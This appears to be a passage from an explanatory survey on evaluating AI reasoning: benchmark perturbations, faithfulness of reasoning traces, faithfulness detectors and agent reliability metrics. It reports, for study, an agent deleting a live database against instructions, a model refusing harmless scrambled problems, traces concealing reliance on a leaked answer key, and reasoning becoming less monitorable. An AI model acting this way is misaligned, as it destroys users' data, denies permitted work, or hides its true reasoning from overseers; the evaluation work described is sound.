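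GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Open-weight models lost much more, with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking losing 47% and Nemotron-7B 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show how well the model can do mathematics.

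The open models' drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret. Language models read text in tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, and some distortions break these chunks apart. Even Gemini, which scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, scored 65% when it ran up and down columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difficulty was in reading the text. The team also limited outputs to 32,000 tokens and counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong, so a model that decoded a problem correctly but slowly could fail because it ran out of space.

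To remove the decoding step, the team put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last one. Accuracy fell in all the open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, while the commercial models held up better. The earlier solutions were irrelevant to the final problem but still made it harder, much as an irrelevant fact in the question does.

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, extended the template method to olympiad problems. Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program, so the organisers can generate new versions and calculate their answers. They also made versions with no solution, for example by removing a necessary premise. They published these examples of failures:

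| Model | Change | Accuracy on original | Accuracy after change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrased | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Adversarial edit by an expert, same answer | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Irrelevant information | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | New names | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | No solution | 100% | 10% |

Each row is a single problem, which the organisers chose as an example of such a failure, so the table doesn't show how common these failures are. The percentages are all multiples of ten, as they would be with ten attempts per version. If so, Gemini's fall from six correct answers to three could easily be chance, but Qwen3.5's fall from ten to one could not. Qwen3-8B also fell from 100% to 10% on another problem that the organisers had made unsolvable.

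Recent models can therefore still fail when a problem is reworded or an irrelevant fact is added, at least on some hard problems. GPT-5.2 failed in this way on a problem that it had solved every time in its original wording. The results on unsolvable versions are more worrying, because both Qwen models solved the original problems every time but were right on the unsolvable versions only 10% of the time. They apparently identified the type of problem but did not detect that it no longer had a solution. A user who leaves out a necessary fact might similarly get a confident answer instead of a request for that fact.

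### Does step-by-step reasoning fail outside the training data?

A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that it works only for problems resembling the training data. Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on letter puzzles they designed.

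The puzzles combined simple operations, such as replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and moving the first letter to the end. Those two steps turn ABCD into NOPQ and then OPQN. The models did well on puzzles like those in training but failed on new combinations of operations, new lengths and new prompt formats. Some of their written steps looked sensible even when the answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces learned patterns and can appear logical when it isn't.

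One objection is that a small network trained only on letter puzzles has had little opportunity to learn anything general. Large models learn from mathematics, code and ordinary prose, and may pick up methods that apply across all of them. Defenders of the claim can answer that a larger model has a wider training distribution but would fail in the same way outside it. That is possible, but hard to test when the distribution is unknown, because any success could be due to similar examples in the training data.

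In principle, a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can carry out a general procedure, one that still works when a problem's details change, though ordinary training may not produce one. Nwadike and colleagues cite theoretical work on how many steps a transformer can carry out. In a single pass, it performs a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the problem. If it can write t(n) intermediate steps for an input of length n, an idealised transformer can simulate any computation of t(n) steps.

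Fu and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether a language model still solves a problem when its details change. They added "I think the answer is w" to each question, where w was a wrong answer, and measured the relative drop in accuracy. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced this drop from 11.2% to 1.5% on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, so the model had learned to resist a distraction in a subject outside that training. On addition, however, the drop rose from 7.2% to 20.4%. The letter puzzles show how a chain of thought can fail, but not how far a large model's reasoning generalises.

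### ARC-AGI-3

Another approach is to give models tasks that are meant to be unfamiliar to everyone. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive environments like small video games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments. According to the foundation's 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March.

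Six months later, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this model had scored 62.7%. The March result was therefore not proof that language models can't handle new kinds of task. The higher score isn't proof of a general procedure either, because developers can train on similar games once a benchmark is known. The foundation keeps the scored environments private, which protects against test-data contamination but doesn't prevent such training.

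The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% that day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text it can refer to). The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models, but a customer will learn more from a score obtained with a harness similar to the one they will use.

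### What stable accuracy can show

An average can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 original problems right and 80 of their variants. It may have solved the same 80 both times, or it may have lost 20 and gained 20 others. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend looking at

P(variant correct | original correct),

the chance of solving a variant given that the model solved the original. In the example this is 100% in one case and 60/80 = 75% in the other. Testers should also repeat the original several times, since a model that solves it only 75% of the time will appear to be upset by changes that have no effect.

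If this probability stays high when a problem's numbers change, the model isn't repeating a stored answer, and if it stays high when irrelevant facts are added, the model isn't using every number it sees. Success on Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems doesn't rule out a stored answer, because a model could unscramble the text, recognise a published AIME problem and recall the result.

No set of variants can rule out every shortcut, because a model could rely on something that all the variants share. The pattern solver would have had perfect accuracy on a thousand problems with new names and numbers, and only a different kind of change exposed its shortcut. A tester can rule out more shortcuts by combining new numbers, irrelevant facts and changed logic in the same problems. Checking the written steps provides separate evidence, since a model can reach a correct answer through invalid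 steps.

In Štefánik and colleagues' competition, entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and try to use the model's internal states to predict whether it will fail on most variants of a given kind. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier trained on the internal states was right 58% of the time and one based on signals of confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points. For now, running the model on the variants is a much better way to find out whether it fails on them.

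## Is the reasoning behind a correct answer valid and faithful?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, testers can check that reasoning as well as the answer. A reasoning trace is valid if its steps are correct and support the conclusion, and faithful if it reflects how the model produced the answer. A correct answer guarantees neither, and a trace can be valid without being faithful, or faithful without being valid.

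### Validity without faithfulness, and the reverse

Suppose a tester asks two models whether 97 is a prime number, and both correctly answer yes.

The first model writes that 97 isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and that larger primes don't need checking because 11 × 11 is more than 97. This reasoning is valid because it is a complete proof that 97 is prime. It isn't faithful, because the tester had accidentally left an answer key in the prompt, and the model would have answered yes for any number that the key listed as prime.

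The second model writes that 97 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it must be prime. This reasoning is faithful because the model did reach its answer this way, but it isn't valid. The same rule would make 91 prime, although 91 = 7 × 13.

Whether validity or faithfulness matters more depends on the use. A mathematician who can check a proof doesn't need to know how the model found it, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion either way. But a bank that uses a model to assess loan applications needs faithful reasoning, because the model could give a sensible argument about an applicant's income when the applicant's postcode actually decided the outcome. Faithful reasoning also helps people predict mistakes, since anyone who knows that the second model checks only 2, 3 and 5 can tell that it will be wrong about 91.

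### The case for judging the process

Nwadike and colleagues argue that tests of reasoning should assess the reasoning trace as well as the answer, mainly because accuracy doesn't show what caused an error. A model that scores 70% may have misread some questions, made arithmetic mistakes or guessed, and each fault needs a different remedy. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model can get answers right by relying on memory or familiar patterns.

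One alternative is to study the reasoning inside the model. Nwadike and colleagues accept that a model can reason without writing anything down, and compare this to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could reason without speech but needed a device before others could follow his thinking. They object to this alternative on practical grounds, because outside researchers usually can't see the weights or internal states of leading commercial models. A written trace is available for more models, and it can be a program that a tester runs or a log of an agent's actions that a tester replays, as well as ordinary prose.

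Nwadike and colleagues dispute the view that real reasoning requires a world model, an internal simulation of how the world behaves. They argue that this view confuses the information a system has with what it does with that information. A system can reason about mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles without simulating anything physical, because they have explicit rules.

The more serious objection is that a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues concede that this happens. They want researchers to measure and improve faithfulness rather than assume it or give up on traces.

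Checking a model's reasoning isn't always worth the effort. If a model claims that 8,633 is 89 × 97, multiplying the two numbers confirms the answer, and the reasoning trace adds nothing. The trace is more useful when checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, or when a tester wants to know whether the same method will work on the next problem.

### Labelling the steps

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A grader who looks only at the answer gives full marks and would have to check each step to catch the invalid crossing-out.

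Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as valid when each step is correct under the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with each other and with the conclusion. Correct steps alone aren't enough. For example, "97 is odd and isn't divisible by 3, so it is prime" starts with two true statements that don't establish the conclusion.

Researchers already have large sets of labels for the correctness of intermediate steps in math solutions. One is PRM800K, a 2023 dataset that covers solutions to problems from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from. Developers can use these labels to measure how often a model's steps are valid and to train it to write better ones.

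Small labelling errors add up over a long trace. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting at least one step in a valid 50-step trace is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%.

Grading is also difficult because reasoning models often detect a mistake in their approach and start again. Counting every wrong step would penalise a model for correcting itself, so testers must decide whether to grade everything the model wrote or only the argument that supports its final answer.

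Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever possible, such as recalculating the arithmetic, testing each constraint in a puzzle, or replaying an agent's tool calls. When no such check exists, a person or another model can grade the trace against written criteria. They consider this weaker evidence because a grader may mistake a plausible step for a correct one.

### Grading whole proofs

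In a competition with numerical answers, such as the AIME, a model can score full marks with an incomplete argument. Proof competitions don't allow this. At the USA Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write full proofs for six problems, and graders score each proof out of seven.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested several leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, before they could enter the training data, and had experts grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model scored below 5%, although some of these models did very well on the AIME, which grades only final answers. A high score for final answers was therefore poor evidence in early 2025 that a model could write a proof.

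That gap soon narrowed for the strongest systems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with full marks on five of the six problems. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs. The results in *Proof or Bluff?* are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability, but they still show that grading proofs can reveal weaknesses that checking answers misses.

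By 2026, the harder problem was finding enough qualified graders. Olympiad problems have known solutions and an agreed marking scheme, while a new research result may have only a few expert readers. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If each took an expert two weeks to check, checking them all would take about 28 years of full-time work.

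### Machine-checked proofs

Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The program checks even the steps that a tired human reader might skip because they look plausible.

The other manuscripts have no such check. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI acknowledges these results could contain errors. Although the same model wrote both kinds of manuscript, they need different review. If a result has no formal proof, an expert needs to examine the whole argument. If it has one, the expert can concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the claim in the paper.

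Even when Lean accepts a proof, a reader has to check that the theorem in the file matches the claim in the paper. Suppose a model claims to have proved that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If the Lean version mistakenly has "odd numbers" in place of "primes", the theorem is easy to prove and Lean will accept the proof, but the claim in the paper will still be unproven. A reader also has to check that the proof doesn't add a convenient assumption as an axiom.

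Formal checking also doesn't show how the model found the result, so it is no evidence of faithfulness. And it requires exact rules, which medicine, law and most everyday decisions lack.

### Inserting an error to test faithfulness

A reasoning trace doesn't directly show what caused an answer, so researchers test faithfulness by changing parts of the reasoning. If a model depends on a step, changing that step should change what follows. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier experiments that give reason for concern, in which models often kept their answers after researchers shortened their reasoning or put errors into it.

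*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) turns this idea into a benchmark of 7,186 items in seven areas: programming, mathematics, logic, tables, biomedical abstracts, law, and reviews of scientific papers. Each item pairs a problem with flawed reasoning that leads towards a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote this reasoning, and GPT-5 removed unsuitable examples.

The test has three stages:

1. The model solves the problem normally, producing reasoning r and an answer a.
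2. The testers give it the problem again and place the flawed reasoning r′ at the start of its own reasoning, as if the model had written it.
3. The model continues from there, producing new reasoning r_new and a new answer a′.

Another model then identifies which answer each part supports. Han and colleagues use only the cases where the inserted reasoning supports a different answer than the model's original reasoning does.

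An output has stance consistency if each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or openly identifies a flaw that justifies the change. The inserted reasoning has causal influence if it changes the stance of the reasoning or the answer:

S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a).

The pair of outputs counts as faithful only if both outputs are consistent and the inserted reasoning has causal influence.

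Han and colleagues tested 12 open models this way, and 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The share of faithful results ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The share rose from 42% to 73% between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but fell from 32% to 28% between the smaller and larger versions of gpt-oss.

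Most models' reasoning was consistent with their answers until the testers inserted other reasoning. Without inserted reasoning, 99% of Qwen3-32B's outputs were consistent, as were 93% of those from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Checking only for this consistency would have revealed few problems with either model.

The stance labels seem fairly reliable, since they agreed with human labels about 95% of the time. Judgments about whether a model had identified a flaw agreed about 94% of the time. The quality of the inserted reasoning varied more by area. In a sample with 20 human judgments per area, reviewers accepted all the examples in law but only 65% in programming and 75% in mathematics. Those two areas also had the lowest faithfulness scores, 24% and 28%, so unsuitable examples may explain part of the result.

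### What happens when a model rejects the error?

A careful model should notice the planted mistake, explain what is wrong and return to its original answer. Under the benchmark's published formulas, this counts as unfaithful. Suppose a model originally answers A and the inserted reasoning supports C:

| What the model does next | New reasoning | New answer | Consistent? | Causal influence? | Result |
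|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the error | C | C | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Explains the error and returns to A | A | A | Yes | No | Unfaithful |
| Returns to A without explanation | A | A | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Continues the error but answers A without explanation | C | A | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Explains the error and chooses B | B | B | Yes | Yes | Faithful |

The second row is an example from the benchmark. A model had to find the shortest distance between two things, and originally gave the correct answer, 4. The inserted reasoning led to 16, the square of the distance. The model pointed out this mistake and returned to its original reasoning and answer, so the formula gives a result of no causal influence.

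The headline figure partly measures how easily a bad argument changes a model's answer. A model that followed every planted error would score 100% if its outputs were otherwise consistent, and a model that detected every error and returned to its original answer would score zero.

The published results allow a rough estimate of this effect. Han and colleagues divide each model's unfaithful results by cause, and the shares add up to about 100%. Averaged over all the models' results, a lack of causal influence accounts for about 36% of the unfaithful ones. An open rejection like the one above has no other fault, so it must fall in this group. At most about 18% of all results could therefore be honest corrections, which still leaves a large share, about 32%, that were unfaithful for other reasons, mainly inconsistency after the insertion.

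However, the benchmark may not have applied its formulas exactly as published. In one example that Han and colleagues present as faithful, Magistral-Small rejects a planted legal argument for C and chooses A. The formula would count this as faithful only if the original reasoning or answer was something other than A, and the example doesn't include the original output. A separate test of GPT-5.1 is also hard to reconcile with the formula, because the reported rate of causal influence was 97% even though the model often recognised the planted error.

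Companies don't let customers write directly into a commercial model's hidden reasoning, so the testers instead put the flawed reasoning in an earlier message and asked the model to continue. GPT-5.1 scored 13% on the mathematics problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87%. Han and colleagues warn that GPT-5.1 scored low largely because it treated the text as somebody else's work and criticised it, which is a sensible response to a bad argument.

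The same issue affects the open models to some extent. The inserted text appears where a model's own reasoning belongs, but the model didn't write it. A model that ignores the text and starts again may still depend on its own reasoning. To test that directly, researchers would have to change a step the model wrote and see whether its later steps and answer change accordingly.

### Accuracy, training and faithfulness

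Han and colleagues also tested whether more accurate models are more faithful. They first removed general differences between models and between subjects, since some models score higher on everything and some subjects are easier for every model. The remaining correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31.

This is good evidence against a strong link, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. It also compares averages for each model and subject, so it doesn't show whether a model's correct answers have more faithful reasoning than its wrong ones. The design also makes a positive correlation less likely because, as Han and colleagues point out, a model that faithfully follows the planted error will give a wrong answer.

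*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in a study of images, using other measures. It trained four models to judge whether an image would persuade people of a message, such as "make coffee at home", and to explain why. Before training, the models often treated the presence of a coffee machine as proof that the image was persuasive. When they explained their judgments, their average accuracy across persuasive and unpersuasive images was 52–62%. Training on explanations from several perspectives raised this to 72–76%.

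The explanations also matched the images and the models' decisions better after training, but there was a trade-off with sensitivity, which is whether a decision changes when researchers alter the visual evidence the explanation cites. An explanation can therefore describe an image accurately and agree with the decision without having much influence on that decision.

The effect of training on faithfulness is less clear in language models. Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning after training on written examples lowered the faithfulness score from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. They suggest the rewards are responsible, because these depend on correct answers and tidy formatting rather than on whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

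But reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's score, which went from 59.3% to 58.7%. The version with both kinds of training had fewer consistency failures than the version with reinforcement learning alone (roughly 16% of results against 24%, calculated from the published shares). It scored lower because the inserted reasoning more often had no influence, in 37% of results against 16%. Some of the apparent loss of faithfulness could therefore be a greater ability to catch planted errors.

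The scores also depend on how finely testers divide the reasoning. Han and colleagues treated it as one block, but in a small trial they required every step to be consistent with the next. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 73% to 47%, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's fell from 58% to 31%. Much of the drop arises because more steps mean more chances for an inconsistency. If each link between steps is consistent 97% of the time, independently of the others, all the links hold in 91% of traces with three links but only 54% of traces with 20, so faithfulness scores from tests with different numbers of steps aren't comparable.

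### Can a faithfulness detector be trusted after a shift?

Running every question twice with planted errors takes a lot of compute, so some researchers train detectors to predict from a trace, or from the model's internal states, whether the trace is faithful. These detectors are classifiers, so distribution shift can affect them just as it affects image classifiers.

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness detectors with 14,996 reasoning traces built from 750 questions. They changed the traces in ways meant to leave faithfulness unaffected, such as paraphrasing them, reordering their steps or translating them. A reliable detector should give the same verdict before and after such a change, and should change its verdict when a trace becomes faithful or unfaithful.

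They compared five existing kinds of detector with their own, also called SIFT. SIFT tracks changes in the model's hidden states during writing and abstains when its confidence is low. In the table, AUROC measures how well a detector ranks faithful traces above unfaithful ones. The third column is the share of verdicts that differed after a harmless change to the trace. The last column is the share of that instability that also appeared when the team retrained the detector with a new random seed and left the trace unchanged.

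| Basis of the detector | AUROC on familiar data | AUROC in a new language | Changed verdicts | Share due to the random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a planted hint | 0.82 | 0.59 | 31% | 30% |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.57 | 28% | 30% |
| Hidden states | 0.79 | 0.62 | 25% | 30% |
| Behaviour and internal features | 0.78 | 0.60 | 27% | 30% |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.48 | 28% | 82% |
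| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.65 | 10% | 27% |

Every detector did worse in a new language, and the one based on attention did no better than guessing. The detector with the best score on familiar data had one of the lowest scores in the new language.

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that sampling causes over 80% of the instability and distribution shift causes the rest. By "sampling" they mean the detector's random seed, not variation in the model's answers. Their results support this conclusion only for the attention detector. For the other five, the changes to the traces account for 70% to 73% of the instability. When all six detectors are pooled, the random seed accounts for about 40%.

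Some of the figures also need an explanation. The seed's share is exactly 30% for four very different detectors, which would be a remarkable coincidence if each had been measured separately. Mohammad and colleagues report a score of 0.72 for SIFT, which combines stability, sensitivity and the share of traces judged, but their published formula and components give about 0.40, mainly because SIFT abstains on 51% of the traces. Other researchers should repeat the measurements before anyone uses the 80% figure to decide what to fix.

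The study's practical advice to train a detector several times and average its scores is more convincing than its headline claim. Averaging reduces the effect of any one seed, and an average over four versions of a simpler detector did about as well as SIFT when both judged the same share of traces.

Two of the paper's theoretical results don't depend on these measurements. One explains why an accurate detector can still give unstable verdicts. Suppose an irrelevant change, such as a longer trace, raises or lowers each trace's score by 0.05 with equal probability. If 20% of traces lie within 0.05 of the threshold for calling a trace faithful, about half of those traces will cross it, so at least 10% of all verdicts will change. AUROC depends on the ranking of all the traces and doesn't show how many lie near the threshold.

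The other result limits every test based on a model's responses to edits, including tests that plant errors. If a faithful model and an unfaithful one respond identically to every edit the tester can make, no detector that uses only those responses can distinguish them. For example, a model that follows its reasoning only when someone has edited it, and otherwise copies an answer key, would pass the same tests as a model that always relies on its reasoning. This resembles the separation theorem for models with the same test scores, and the remedy is similar. The tester needs a different kind of edit or access to the model's internal states.

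### Why an imperfectly faithful trace is still useful

Traces still have some value despite these problems. Nwadike and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who argue that many tests wrongly require a trace to mention everything that influenced the answer. A hint can affect an answer through the written reasoning even if the model never mentions the hint. The reasoning is then an incomplete account of the causes, but it still helped produce the answer. Measured faithfulness can also be much higher when testers examine several traces for the same question, since one may mention a hint that another leaves out.

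The value of an incomplete trace depends on what a reader finds in it. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers rely on a leaked answer key, and the model mentions the key in 40 of those cases and in no others. Each mention identifies a real problem, so reading the traces exposes 40 faulty answers that an accuracy score would count as correct. The other 960 traces look clean, but 60 of them are not:

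60 / 960 = 6.3%.

A clean trace therefore reduces the chance of a hidden problem only from 10% to about 6%. If the model mentioned the key in 90 of the 100 cases, that chance would fall to 10 / 910, or 1.1%, and a clean trace would be much better evidence.

Testers can find out which situation they are in only by planting hints and counting how often the model mentions them. They can't apply the result to another model, because training can change how much a model discloses. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that problems were harder to detect from what the model wrote.

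## How consistently do AI agents succeed across runs and conditions?

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or changing a customer's booking. A language model chooses the actions, and a harness, also called a scaffold, connects it to its tools. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also counts memory, permissions and human oversight as parts of the system, because a failure can occur even when every part seems to work. In the paper's example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

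Developers usually summarise an agent's performance as its average success rate on a set of tasks. That average doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time, what steps it takes, or how much harm its failures cause. Harm matters especially for agents because some of their actions are hard to undo. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They propose twelve metrics to describe what the average leaves out.

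### Two agents with 80% success

Suppose a company tests two agents on the same ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same eight and fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 80%.

Outcome consistency measures the difference between them:

C_out = (1/T) · Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

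| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five successes in five runs of a random task | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

Most companies would prefer the steady agent for refunds, because each customer gets only one run and the company can send the two difficult kinds of request to a person. But the erratic agent is better for programming problems with thorough tests, because a developer can run it until the tests pass and will almost always get a working program.

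Testers can only estimate p_t from a few runs, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent's true chance of success is p, its expected score from K runs is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

With five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because it sometimes gets the same result five times by luck. So scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable. Scores from the preprint are not comparable either, because it used a faulty formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, even one that the agent solved in four of five runs.

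An agent that fails consistently can also get a high consistency score. The least accurate of the 15 agents that Princeton lists succeeded 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than most of the others'.

### Routes, conditions, confidence and harm

Rabanser and colleagues group their metrics into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they found to be recurring concerns in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

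Consistency covers an agent's actions and resource use as well as its outcomes. Suppose one run of a coding task goes "search, read, edit, test" and another goes "read, search, edit, test". Both runs use the same mix of actions, so the agent's distributional trajectory consistency is 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two changes, so its sequential trajectory consistency is 0.5. Resource consistency is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of the amount used divided by its mean, averaged over resources such as money and time. Two runs that cost $8 and $12 have a CV of 0.2 and score 0.82.

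Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change in conditions:

R = min(acc_changed / acc_original, 1).

Each of three ratios divides an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The three changes are faults in the agent's tools, different data formats, and rewordings of the task. Like the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, these ratios can be high even when the agent performs poorly in both conditions.

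Three metrics measure predictability using the confidence that the agent states after finishing: calibration (one minus the ECE), discrimination (the AUROC), and one minus the Brier score.

Safety here means only that an agent's failures do limited harm. Compliance, S_comp, is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. The harm score, S_harm, is one minus the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. If a task has several violations, only the worst one counts. The two combine into

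safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400 on customer service tasks, so its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. A company that must keep agents from deleting databases needs to know the number of high-severity violations as well as the score.

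### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The results therefore don't cover later systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web browsing, code or attached files, and each has a short answer that the agent must match exactly. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 that those researchers had verified. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

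According to the paper, every agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, set to zero where possible. Results still varied because of small differences in how the hardware rounds and orders calculations. Many agents run at a higher temperature in practice and may be less consistent than in these tests.

To change the conditions, the team did three things:

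- It had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with the typing errors and abbreviations of real users.
- It made 20% of tool calls go wrong, for example through a timeout or a server error.
- It changed formats and names in the data, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and "flight_number" to "flightNumber".

GPT-4o also read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

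### What improved and what didn't

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Group | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
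| | Changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Reworded tasks | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Brier | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Harm | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Consistency may be lower on GAIA because browsing the open web allows many more routes to an answer than using a booking system does.

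The gains look small partly because many robustness scores were already close to 1, which left the overall score little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score each measure closed. Between Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5% and reliability from 0.81 to 0.89. The failure rate fell by 48% and the distance from a perfect reliability score by 42%, so on this benchmark at least, reliability improved nearly as much as accuracy.

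These two sets of scores also show how little data some comparisons rest on. The figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, since 62 successes in 78 runs make 79.5%. The outcome consistency scores imply that GPT-5.5 (0.829) had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 (0.795) on six, so the difference between the scores comes from a single task.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with a success rate of 80.0%, had an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. Even on τ-bench, most agents gained no more from skipping their least confident cases than from skipping cases at random. An operator who reviewed only low-confidence cases would therefore miss many errors.

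Agents usually took similar actions from one run to the next but varied the order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

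### Wording and tool faults

Agents handled tool faults well but remained sensitive to wording. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 for reworded tasks, equivalent to a fall in accuracy from 60.3% to about 53%. GPT-5.5 scored 1.000, so not every model has this problem. Rewording hurt several models' performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent that slightly misreads a task in a booking system still has only a few sensible actions to choose from, but on the web the same mistake can lead it to run a different search, and later steps then build on that mistake.

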